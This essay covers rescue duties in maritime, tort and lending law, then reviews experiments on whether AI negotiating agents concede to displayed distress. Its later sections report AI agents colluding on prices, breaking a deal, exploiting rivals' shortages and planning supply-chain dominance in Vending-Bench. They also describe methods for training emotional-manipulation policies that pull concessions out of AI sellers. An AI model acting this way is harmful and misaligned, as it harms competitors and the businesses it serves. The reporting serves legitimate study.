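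Ordinary contract law is slower to interfere when one party profits from another's distress. Duress requires illegitimate pressure, such as a carrier's threat to keep a customer's cargo unless he pays more than they had agreed. Someone who only charges a desperate buyer a high price has usually made no such threat. Unconscionability covers some of these cases, because a court may refuse to enforce a harsh bargain when one side knowingly took advantage of the other's serious weakness. In *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), for example, Australia's High Court released an elderly couple with limited English who had mortgaged their property to support their son's failing business without understanding what they were signing. *Contractual Holdup* (Shavell, 2007) describes how the law can void the contract or limit the price when someone gives in to a very disadvantageous demand. The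 choice matters in a rescue, because a tug master who expected to lose his whole fee would have less reason to leave port. Duress and unconscionability both restrict what one party can take from another in distress, but neither doctrine obliges anyone to deal with a person in distress.

### Calls that go unanswered

Under the 1989 salvage convention, a reward can't exceed the value of the property saved, and people owe nothing for the rescue of their own lives. A salvor can therefore earn a large reward for saving a container ship with $50 million of cargo, but almost nothing for rescuing fifty migrants from an inflatable boat, so anyone who rescues them has to do it out of concern, habit or duty.

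Rescuing people at sea can also be very expensive. *The Historical Origins of the Duty to Save Life at Sea* (2022) notes that the treaties have no clear rules about where rescued people should land or which state has to step in. In August 2020, the tanker *Maersk Etienne* picked up 27 people at the request of the Maltese authorities. Malta then refused to let them ashore, and they spent more than five weeks on the ship. If a tanker costs $20,000 a day to run, that is over $700,000. Other masters who come across a crowded boat will probably have heard about the case.

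States can also pass responsibility for a rescue to each other. On 11 October 2013, people on a sinking boat south of Lampedusa repeatedly phoned the Italian authorities, who referred them to Malta because the boat was in Malta's rescue zone. An Italian navy ship was closer than any Maltese vessel. More than 200 people died. In 2021, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Italy had failed to protect their right to life, but the committee can't fine a state or force it to pay. Galani points out in *Human Rights Obligations in Maritime Search and Rescue* that the treaties that impose the duty to assist contain no human rights obligations, and argues for judging rescue operations by human rights law.

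Sometimes nobody can identify who refused to help. In 2011, 72 people left Tripoli in a small boat that ran out of fuel and drifted for two weeks. The Italian coastguard broadcast their position. Survivors said that a military helicopter lowered water and biscuits but never returned, and that a large naval ship later came close and then sailed away. Sixty-three people died. Investigators for the Council of Europe couldn't establish whose helicopter or ship it was. Penalties for failing to rescue can't deter people who expect to stay anonymous.

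In other cases, the main problem was whether rescuers believed the callers. On 24 November 2021, at least 27 people died when an inflatable boat sank in the Channel, after some of them had phoned for help. Evidence to the Cranston Inquiry described a widespread view among British coastguard staff that callers from small boats exaggerated their danger. Anyone who held that view would have seen the calls as weak evidence of distress. A legal duty doesn't solve this, because officers who think they have already met it, or that a boat is in no real danger, won't think it requires them to do anything more. It is still sensible to treat the calls as true, because an unnecessary trip does much less harm than failing to reach people in danger.

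These cases prove that masters, navies and coastguards have failed to respond, but they can't show how often, because a boat that sinks before anyone hears from it leaves no record of who might have helped.

### On land

A drunk man rented a canoe in Massachusetts and overturned it. His estate claimed that he clung to it for half an hour shouting for help, and that the canoe's owner heard him and did nothing. In *Osterlind v. Hill* (1928), the court held that the owner was not liable for his death even if all of this was true.

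Under the general common-law rule, a bystander has no duty to save a stranger, however easy it would be. Groninger, in *No Duty to Rescue*, lists five exceptions: negligently causing the injury, innocently causing it, a special relationship, a rescue already undertaken, and a statutory duty. Scordato (2025), in *Empirical Instrumentalist Analysis*, still treats the absence of a general duty in American tort law as something to explain and perhaps to change.

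Germany imposes a general duty to help in emergencies. Section 323c of its Criminal Code punishes anyone who fails to help in an accident or emergency when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them, in particular when they could help without putting themselves in considerable danger or neglecting other important duties. The penalty is a fine or up to a year in prison.

In 2016, an elderly man collapsed in the lobby of a bank in Essen. Several customers walked round or stepped over him to use the machines, and he later died. A court fined three of them between €2,400 and €3,600. Calling an ambulance would have taken a few minutes, so even a one in ten chance of such a fine would have given a purely self-interested person enough reason to call. But the police could trace these customers only because the bank had cameras in the lobby, and on an unlit street the chance of a fine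 would have been close to zero.

Vermont has a duty much like the German one. Anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm must give reasonable assistance if they can do so without danger to themselves or interference with important duties to others, unless somebody else is already helping. Wilful violation carries a fine of at most $100. Even if the state caught every offender, a purely self-interested person would help only if he preferred helping to losing $100. If it caught one in twenty, the expected fine would be at most $5. The statute may influence people by showing them what others expect, but it gives an indifferent person very little reason to act.

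Heavier penalties could make refusals to help harder to detect. Volokh (1999) argues in *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law* that bystanders don't divide neatly into good and bad. Someone who panics during an attack and does nothing may feel ashamed the next day and decide to tell the police what he saw. If doing nothing was a crime, he has a reason to keep quiet. If he does, the police lose a witness to the attack, and probably their best evidence that he failed to help.

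### Rescues without a duty

The American rule lets people legally walk away, so rescue records can show what they do without a legal duty to help. David Hyman, a law professor, spent more than four years going through such records, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. His article *Rescue Without Law* (2006) drew on more than twenty sources and found about 1.6 documented refusals a year in the United States in cases where someone could have helped safely. It also found at least 946 rescues a year that were not dangerous to the rescuer and 243 that were, or about 740 rescues for every refusal.

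The 243 dangerous rescues are especially hard to explain by law, because neither the German nor the Vermont duty requires people to put themselves in serious danger. The counts don't show whether the rescuers acted from altruism, empathy or a sense that they ought to help.

The ratio alone is weak evidence of how often bystanders help, since a rescue can win a medal and a story in the local paper, while somebody who drives past an accident rarely tells anyone. Hyman's sources must have missed most refusals, and many rescues too, such as a parent pulling a neighbour's child out of a pool. If refusals were in fact as common as rescues, they would have to be 740 times less likely to be recorded. If one rescue in ten is recorded, that would mean one refusal in 7,400. This isn't plausible for cases like *Osterlind*, with a body, a witness and a grieving family, but it may be for people who walk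 past a man slumped in a doorway and assume that he is drunk.

Hyman also asked whether rescue is more common in states that require it. In *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?*, he names three states that had a general duty to rescue when he published: Vermont, Rhode Island and Minnesota. They have a little over 2 percent of the American population, so at the national rate one would expect about one documented refusal among them every 27 years. With so few cases, a statute that halved refusals would be hard to tell from one that did nothing.

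### Borrowers in trouble

Lenders are easier to regulate than bystanders because they keep records, need permission to operate, and a single firm deals with thousands of people in difficulty.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) strengthened its rules on borrowers in financial difficulty in November 2024. A consumer lender must treat customers who are in or approaching arrears with "forbearance and due consideration". It should look at each customer's circumstances and consider measures such as reducing or waiving interest, deferring payments or accepting token amounts for a while. It may not pressure customers to clear the debt in unreasonably large instalments or to borrow more to pay it. A mortgage lender may repossess a home only when all other reasonable attempts to resolve the problem have failed.

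Suppose a borrower tells a profit-seeking lender that she is too ill to work. Without rules, the lender might move sooner to recover its money, as the self-interested landlord did. Under the FCA's rules, her message obliges the lender to consider giving her more time, even if it doesn't care about her illness. It will probably ask for details of her income and spending to check that she qualifies.

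A lender might prefer not to know that a customer is in trouble, so the rules make it watch for signs of this in her payment record. It can't escape the duty by leaving her letter unopened. If it treats her badly, she can complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the firm if she accepts it. This gives the person most likely to notice a breach an easy way to report it, which the people in the drifting boat didn't have.

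Even so, large banks have broken earlier versions of these duties for years at a time. In 2020, the FCA fined Barclays £26 million for its treatment of borrowers in difficulty between 2014 and 2018, and the bank paid about £273 million in redress to roughly 1.5 million customers. In 2024, the FCA fined TSB £10.9 million for failings from 2014 to 2020, and TSB paid nearly £100 million in redress.

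Most of what these banks paid was redress, which returns money to customers and may only cancel what the bank gained by mistreating them. If Barclays had gained the full £273 million, being caught would have left it £26 million worse off than complying, so a profit-maximising bank would have complied only if it expected to be caught more than 91 percent of the time. The real threshold was probably lower, because redress can include compensation for distress, from which the bank gained nothing, and a scandal harms a bank in other ways. If the gain was half the redress, the threshold falls to 46 percent, which is still a high rate of detection to expect for mistreatment that happens in private phone calls.

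Fines can't show how common compliance is, because the FCA investigates firms it already suspects. In 2022, it reported that it had told 32 lenders to change how they treated struggling customers, which suggests that the problem went beyond a few banks. Comparable evidence on the rules introduced in 2024 would have to cover ordinary cases as well as those that led to complaints.

Some of the failures came from the instructions banks gave their staff. When the FCA fined three banks in the Lloyds group £64 million in 2020 over their handling of mortgage arrears, it criticised, among other things, a rule that call handlers needed a senior colleague's approval to accept less than a set share of the monthly payment. A call handler who believed the borrower, felt sorry for her and knew the bank had a duty to treat her fairly might still be unable to accept the amount she could afford.

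## AI agents as the counterpart: experiments and trials

A company may instruct an AI agent that deals with customers to make as much money as possible, then find that the agent gives money away to people who ask for it. This is the opposite of the problem at a bank whose rules hold back sympathetic call handlers.

Developers build these agents on large language models. They first train a model to predict the next word in human writing, where people who describe a misfortune often get sympathy and sometimes get help. They then train it further to give helpful and considerate answers. If a company later tells the model to maximise profit, that instruction is only one influence on its replies and doesn't make it a true maximiser. The proof that a maximiser ignores displayed need may therefore not apply to it.

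Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmoDistill* that training a model to be polite and accommodating becomes a liability when the model bargains, because emotional language can sway it against its user's interests.

An agent that gives way like this behaves somewhat like a counterpart with a concern weight above zero, though that doesn't establish that it feels anything. Even as a description of its behavior, the comparison may be poor, because a counterpart that gave weight to the signaller's welfare would concede more when the need was greater. To test whether AI agents do this, researchers would have to vary the severity of the need, but most experiments vary the tone of the messages.

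### Does pleading work?

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, made copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 bargain with each other in three games. In one, two copies had to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. In another, a seller whose item had cost 40 haggled with a buyer who would pay up to 60. In the third, the copies swapped two kinds of resources. One copy always bargained normally. The other either did the same or followed instructions to fake desperation and beg, or to be sly and insulting. Each pairing played each game 80 times. Faking desperation raised a copy's payoff by about 20 percent.

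Insults also won concessions from GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence of sympathy even in that model, which is now old. When the copy that had to ask for a share of the $100 behaved normally, it almost never got more than half. When it was insulting, it got more than half in 82 percent of the games that had a winner. Its average payoff was still only about $49, much the same as without the insults, because some talks ended with no deal.

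A begging opponent could also benefit from GPT-4's tendency to split the difference between the last two offers, without arousing anything like pity. If a seller asks 60 and the buyer offers 40, the next price is 50, but if the buyer offers 30, it is 45. An instruction to beg might make a buyer start lower, which would bring down the price even if the begging itself had no effect on the seller. The phone-sale experiments fixed the buyer's offers, but here the instruction could change the offers as well as the words. Later experiments with AI agents have the same weakness.

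GPT-4 sometimes gave money away when nobody had pleaded. In one variant of the game, the item was worth about ten times as much to the buyer as it had cost the seller. The buyer answered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41 percent of those games, compared with 11 percent in the ordinary game. These offers were probably mistakes rather than acts of kindness, since the seller had asked for less. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference.

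In the standard ultimatum game, GPT-4 accepted nearly every offer above zero, as a player maximising its own payoff would. When Bianchi and colleagues added a third turn, which shouldn't matter to such a player, GPT-4 was less likely to accept smaller shares. They suspect that it had memorised the textbook answer to the standard game. If so, how selfish an agent looks can depend on whether the test was in its training data.

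Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, ran the buying and selling game 1,737 times with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave each side one of seven personas, including a control with no particular personality. The seller's cost was again 40 and the buyer's limit 60. The buyer won if the price was below 50, and the seller won if it was above. The table shows results for three of the personas, averaged over opponents of every kind.

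| Persona | Average price as buyer | Games won as buyer | Average price as seller | Games won as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50.99 | 48% | 47.54 | 33% |
| Desperate | 46.74 | 61% | 47.50 | 44% |
| Competitive | 46.38 | 63% | 55.96 | 65% |

Desperate buyers paid about 4 less than control buyers, but so did buyers who simply pushed hard. Desperate sellers won more often than control sellers without raising their average price, so they must have won by less or lost by more. Competitive sellers raised their average price by about 8. If the models had been conceding out of concern for an opponent in trouble, needy sellers should probably have got a better price too, as needy buyers did.

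A plea can also work when the other side risks losing the deal, as one published game shows. A desperate seller asked for 80. A competitive buyer wrote in its private reasoning that the emotional appeal looked like a tactic, and told the seller, "This is business, not charity." By the end, the buyer had offered 48, and the seller tearfully begged for 50. The buyer agreed, reasoning that 50 was well below its limit and that the seller might otherwise walk away. A maximiser could have made the same choice for the same reason. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, but here it is consistent with a fear of losing the deal, which is probably also what moved the selfish phone sellers.

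### Sad buyers and sad sellers

In a much larger experiment, sad buyers reached far fewer deals. Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, gave buyers and sellers one of six emotional states each, including neutral, and had them haggle over 350 real products. With five models, two budgets and three repetitions, the design called for 378,000 negotiations. These are some of the results for buyers:

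| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average discount |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.91% | 10.1% |
| Neutral | 15.33% | 8.6% |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 10.0% |
| Fear | 3.52% | 17.4% |

Sellers lowered their prices faster for buyers instructed to be sad than for neutral ones (0.083 against 0.063 on a measure that adjusts for the retail price). Buyers had the final say on whether to accept, and sad buyers rejected slightly more deals than neutral buyers did. More of their negotiations also ran out of time, 35 percent against 28 percent. The instruction to be sad seems to have made buyers worse at closing a deal rather than making sellers less willing to offer one.

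The deal rates are also low partly by design. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was only 80 percent of the seller's wholesale cost, and the seller had orders not to sell below cost. No acceptable deal was possible, so the agents should have given up. If all of these negotiations failed, sad buyers made a deal in about 13 percent of the remaining negotiations and neutral buyers in about 31 percent. The buyer's budget in the remaining negotiations was 20 percent above the full retail price, so even the neutral agents were poor at haggling.

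The models were also fairly old. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was probably Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts told agents how to behave as well as what to express. Sad agents were told to be moderately flexible, and frightened ones to avoid risky concessions. When Luca and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts that only named the emotion, sad buyers made a deal about 6 percent of the time and neutral buyers about 15 percent, averaged over all the sellers' emotions. The extra instructions therefore can't explain most of the gap, though the word "sadness" alone may change how a model bargains.

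Sad sellers are a better test of whether distress wins anything, because the buyer sees the sadness and then makes the final decision. Neutral buyers reached a deal with 15.0 percent of sad sellers and 16.4 percent of neutral ones. Across all buyers, sad sellers who made a sale gave an average discount of 13.1 percent, compared with 16.0 percent for neutral sellers. This slightly better price is the closest the study comes to a concession to distress by the party with the power to refuse. However, sad sellers also lowered their prices faster than neutral ones over the negotiations as a whole, so the small difference in discounts is hard to interpret.

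### What makes an agent softer or harder

Different models respond to the same emotion differently. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had AI buyers and sellers negotiate over 20 items priced from $50 to $5,000. The sellers were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, with no instructions about emotion. The buyers used the same three models, and each expressed one emotion throughout.

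GPT-5-mini sellers conceded more to angry or disgusted buyers but held firm against sad or frightened ones. DeepSeek sellers were more susceptible to sadness and fear, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sellers barely responded to any fixed emotion. However, Long and colleagues also report that only GPT-5-mini buyers used emotion to beat their ordinary results against DeepSeek, so the evidence on that model is not entirely consistent. The three sellers had the same task, so their different reactions most likely come from differences in how their developers trained them.

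The same model can bargain harder or softer depending on its persona. In the experiment by Jeon and colleagues, the selfish persona pays little attention to emotional appeals and gives nothing up without a clear reason. Selfish sellers got an average of 51.57, compared with 47.54 for control sellers and 43.63 for altruistic ones. The gap of about 8 between selfish and altruistic sellers is large for a game where the seller's cost and the buyer's limit are only 20 apart. Because these averages cover every kind of buyer, they show that a selfish persona makes an agent tougher in general, but not how much of that toughness is resistance to pleading.

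One constant emotion may also be much easier to resist than an opponent that can practise. *EvoEmo* mainly presents a method for training such opponents. A buyer's policy sets how likely each of seven emotions is to follow the current one. A program starts with a group of random policies, tests each one in simulated sales, and scores it on how much the buyer saves and how quickly. It keeps the best policies, mixes parts of others, makes some random changes and repeats the process. In one test, the buyer's savings rose from 11.4 percent of the asking price after one round to 41.7 percent after five.

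Buyers trained this way got better prices from all three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and almost always reached a deal. The results probably overstate how well the method works, because the buyers practised on the same opponents they faced in the test. The successful policies could also mix sadness with anger or happiness, so the results aren't evidence that the sellers had anything like pity. But given these results, an agent's owner can't infer much from a test in which the agent ignored a sad message.

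For *EmoDistill*, Long and colleagues trained a small model on records of negotiations between larger models, 8,000 for each of four subjects. One part of the system learned which of 28 emotions to express at each point, and another learned how to word it. They scored the agent out of 100 on how much of its goal it achieved, with zero for a failed negotiation. On 20 new debt cases, the trained agent scored 72.2, the same small model without training scored 8.8, and a much larger untrained model scored 5.0.

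Debt was the most favourable of the four subjects. In negotiations over disaster rescue, the trained agent scored 30.0, below the 37.9 the small model scored without training. Its success also depended on the counterpart. On debt cases, it scored 68.9 against GPT-4o, which it hadn't met in training, but only 13.3 against a model even smaller than itself. A counterpart may have to be fairly capable before skilful language can influence it, though a very weak model may just be bad at reaching agreements.

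Most of the agent's improvement over 8.8 on the debt cases didn't depend on choosing an emotion, since a version trained without emotion labels scored up to 55.0. That version may still have learned some emotional language, because other agents had written its training messages to convey particular emotions. The agent could choose from 28 emotions, so the experiment tests emotional bargaining in general and doesn't isolate how much a display of distress would win by itself.

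### Agents that run a shop

In all of these experiments, one AI agent wrote the pleas and another answered them, and no real money changed hands. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, human customers could try to persuade an agent to give up its profits. For about a month in 2025, the company had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI safety. The agent was instructed to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message.

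Anthropic's staff persuaded the AI agent running the shop to issue many discount codes and sometimes to lower a price it had already quoted. It also gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering staff a 25 percent discount even though nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

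Anthropic describes the customers asking and cajoling but mentions no displays of hardship, so they don't seem to have needed any to win concessions. The company speculates that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree to requests. That is plausible, but the agent also failed to make money when agreeing would have been profitable. When a customer offered it $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

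Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer versions of Claude, gave the shopkeeper better tools and appointed another AI agent as its chief executive. The chief executive set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items halved. But when the shopkeeper asked permission to be lenient with customers, the chief executive refused more than a hundred requests and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop more per item than discounts.

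Delegating to a tougher agent can protect someone who finds it difficult to refuse, but the delegate here was no tougher than the shopkeeper. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they had many of the same weaknesses. Changes that left less to the agents' judgement worked better. The shopkeeper could now always see what it had paid for an item, had to research costs before quoting a price, and could collect payment before ordering. Unwise discounts also fell because the instructions were more forceful and the staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Even so, Anthropic concluded that the models made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

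Claude has been much less friendly to competitors. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude took advantage of rivals desperate for stock by selling them chocolate bars at a considerable markup. This fits the theory that a seller with no concern for a buyer will charge her more on learning that she urgently needs the goods. But one episode in a simulation doesn't show how often a rival's shortage leads to a higher price.

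Several differences could explain the contrast with the office shop. The customers in the office were people, while the rivals in the simulation were other agents competing for the same sales. The simulation is also a contest that scores agents on the money they make, and the versions of Claude were different. The rivals' being AI agents can't be the whole reason they were treated harshly, because Claude agents also traded with each other in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where one offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself and the seller's agent replied, "I love this so much!"

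Conduct towards rivals also varies between versions of the same model. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 didn't do this, though it still sometimes fixed prices, and it performed worse as a business. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, went back to the earlier behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model's plan to lock a rival into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". A company that upgrades its agent may therefore not notice that the new version treats rivals more harshly or more leniently until somebody tests it.

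GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in a July 2026 round. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they could email each other under pseudonyms. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), all three were paying $1.50 for a bottled drink, and Sol persuaded the others to agree to charge at least $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14. The accounts don't mention distress, but an agent that breaks an agreement for a one-cent advantage would probably not be a generous creditor to a rival short of cash.

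### Who pays for the concession

An AI agent that gives a shop's customer a refund she isn't entitled to is spending the shop's money, whereas the uncle who bails out his niece is spending his own. The agent has no savings or job to lose, so it doesn't share the loss unless its developers or instructions make it do so.

An AI agent may also give a persistent signaller more chances than a person would. A clerk would remember a customer who had already told three different stories, but if the agent keeps no record across conversations, the customer can start again each time. If a false plea works only one time in 20, someone who tries it in 20 separate conversations has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A customer could also have her own AI agent write the messages.

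A company can limit these losses with rules the agent cannot change, such as a price floor in the checkout system or a cap on refunds. It can also instruct the agent to ignore emotional appeals, give it a tougher persona or choose a model that is harder to sway. Each of these makes the agent more like the maximiser, and so less likely to help people whose hardship is real.

Suppose an online shop gets 1,000 requests a month for $40 refunds that its rules don't allow, and 300 come from people in serious trouble. If the shop's AI agent grants every request, the shop pays $40,000, including $28,000 to people who aren't in trouble. If the agent refuses every request, the shop pays nothing, but all 300 people in trouble are turned away. If the agent asks for evidence, perhaps 240 of the 300 can provide it and 70 of the others can fake it. The shop then pays $12,400, and 60 people in serious trouble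 get no refund.

An owner who cared only about this month's money would choose the agent that always refuses. An owner who thought it worth $60 to help a customer in real trouble, because she felt for them or expected them to come back, would do best with the agent that asks for evidence. That agent would leave her $2,000 ahead, while one that agreed to everything would leave her $22,000 behind.

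An agent may be more or less lenient than its principal wants. A British lender could break the rules on forbearance if its agent ignored a borrower's illness, however much money the agent saved. A landlord who would be happy to give a tenant six more weeks may never hear her request because his rent-collection program has already refused it.
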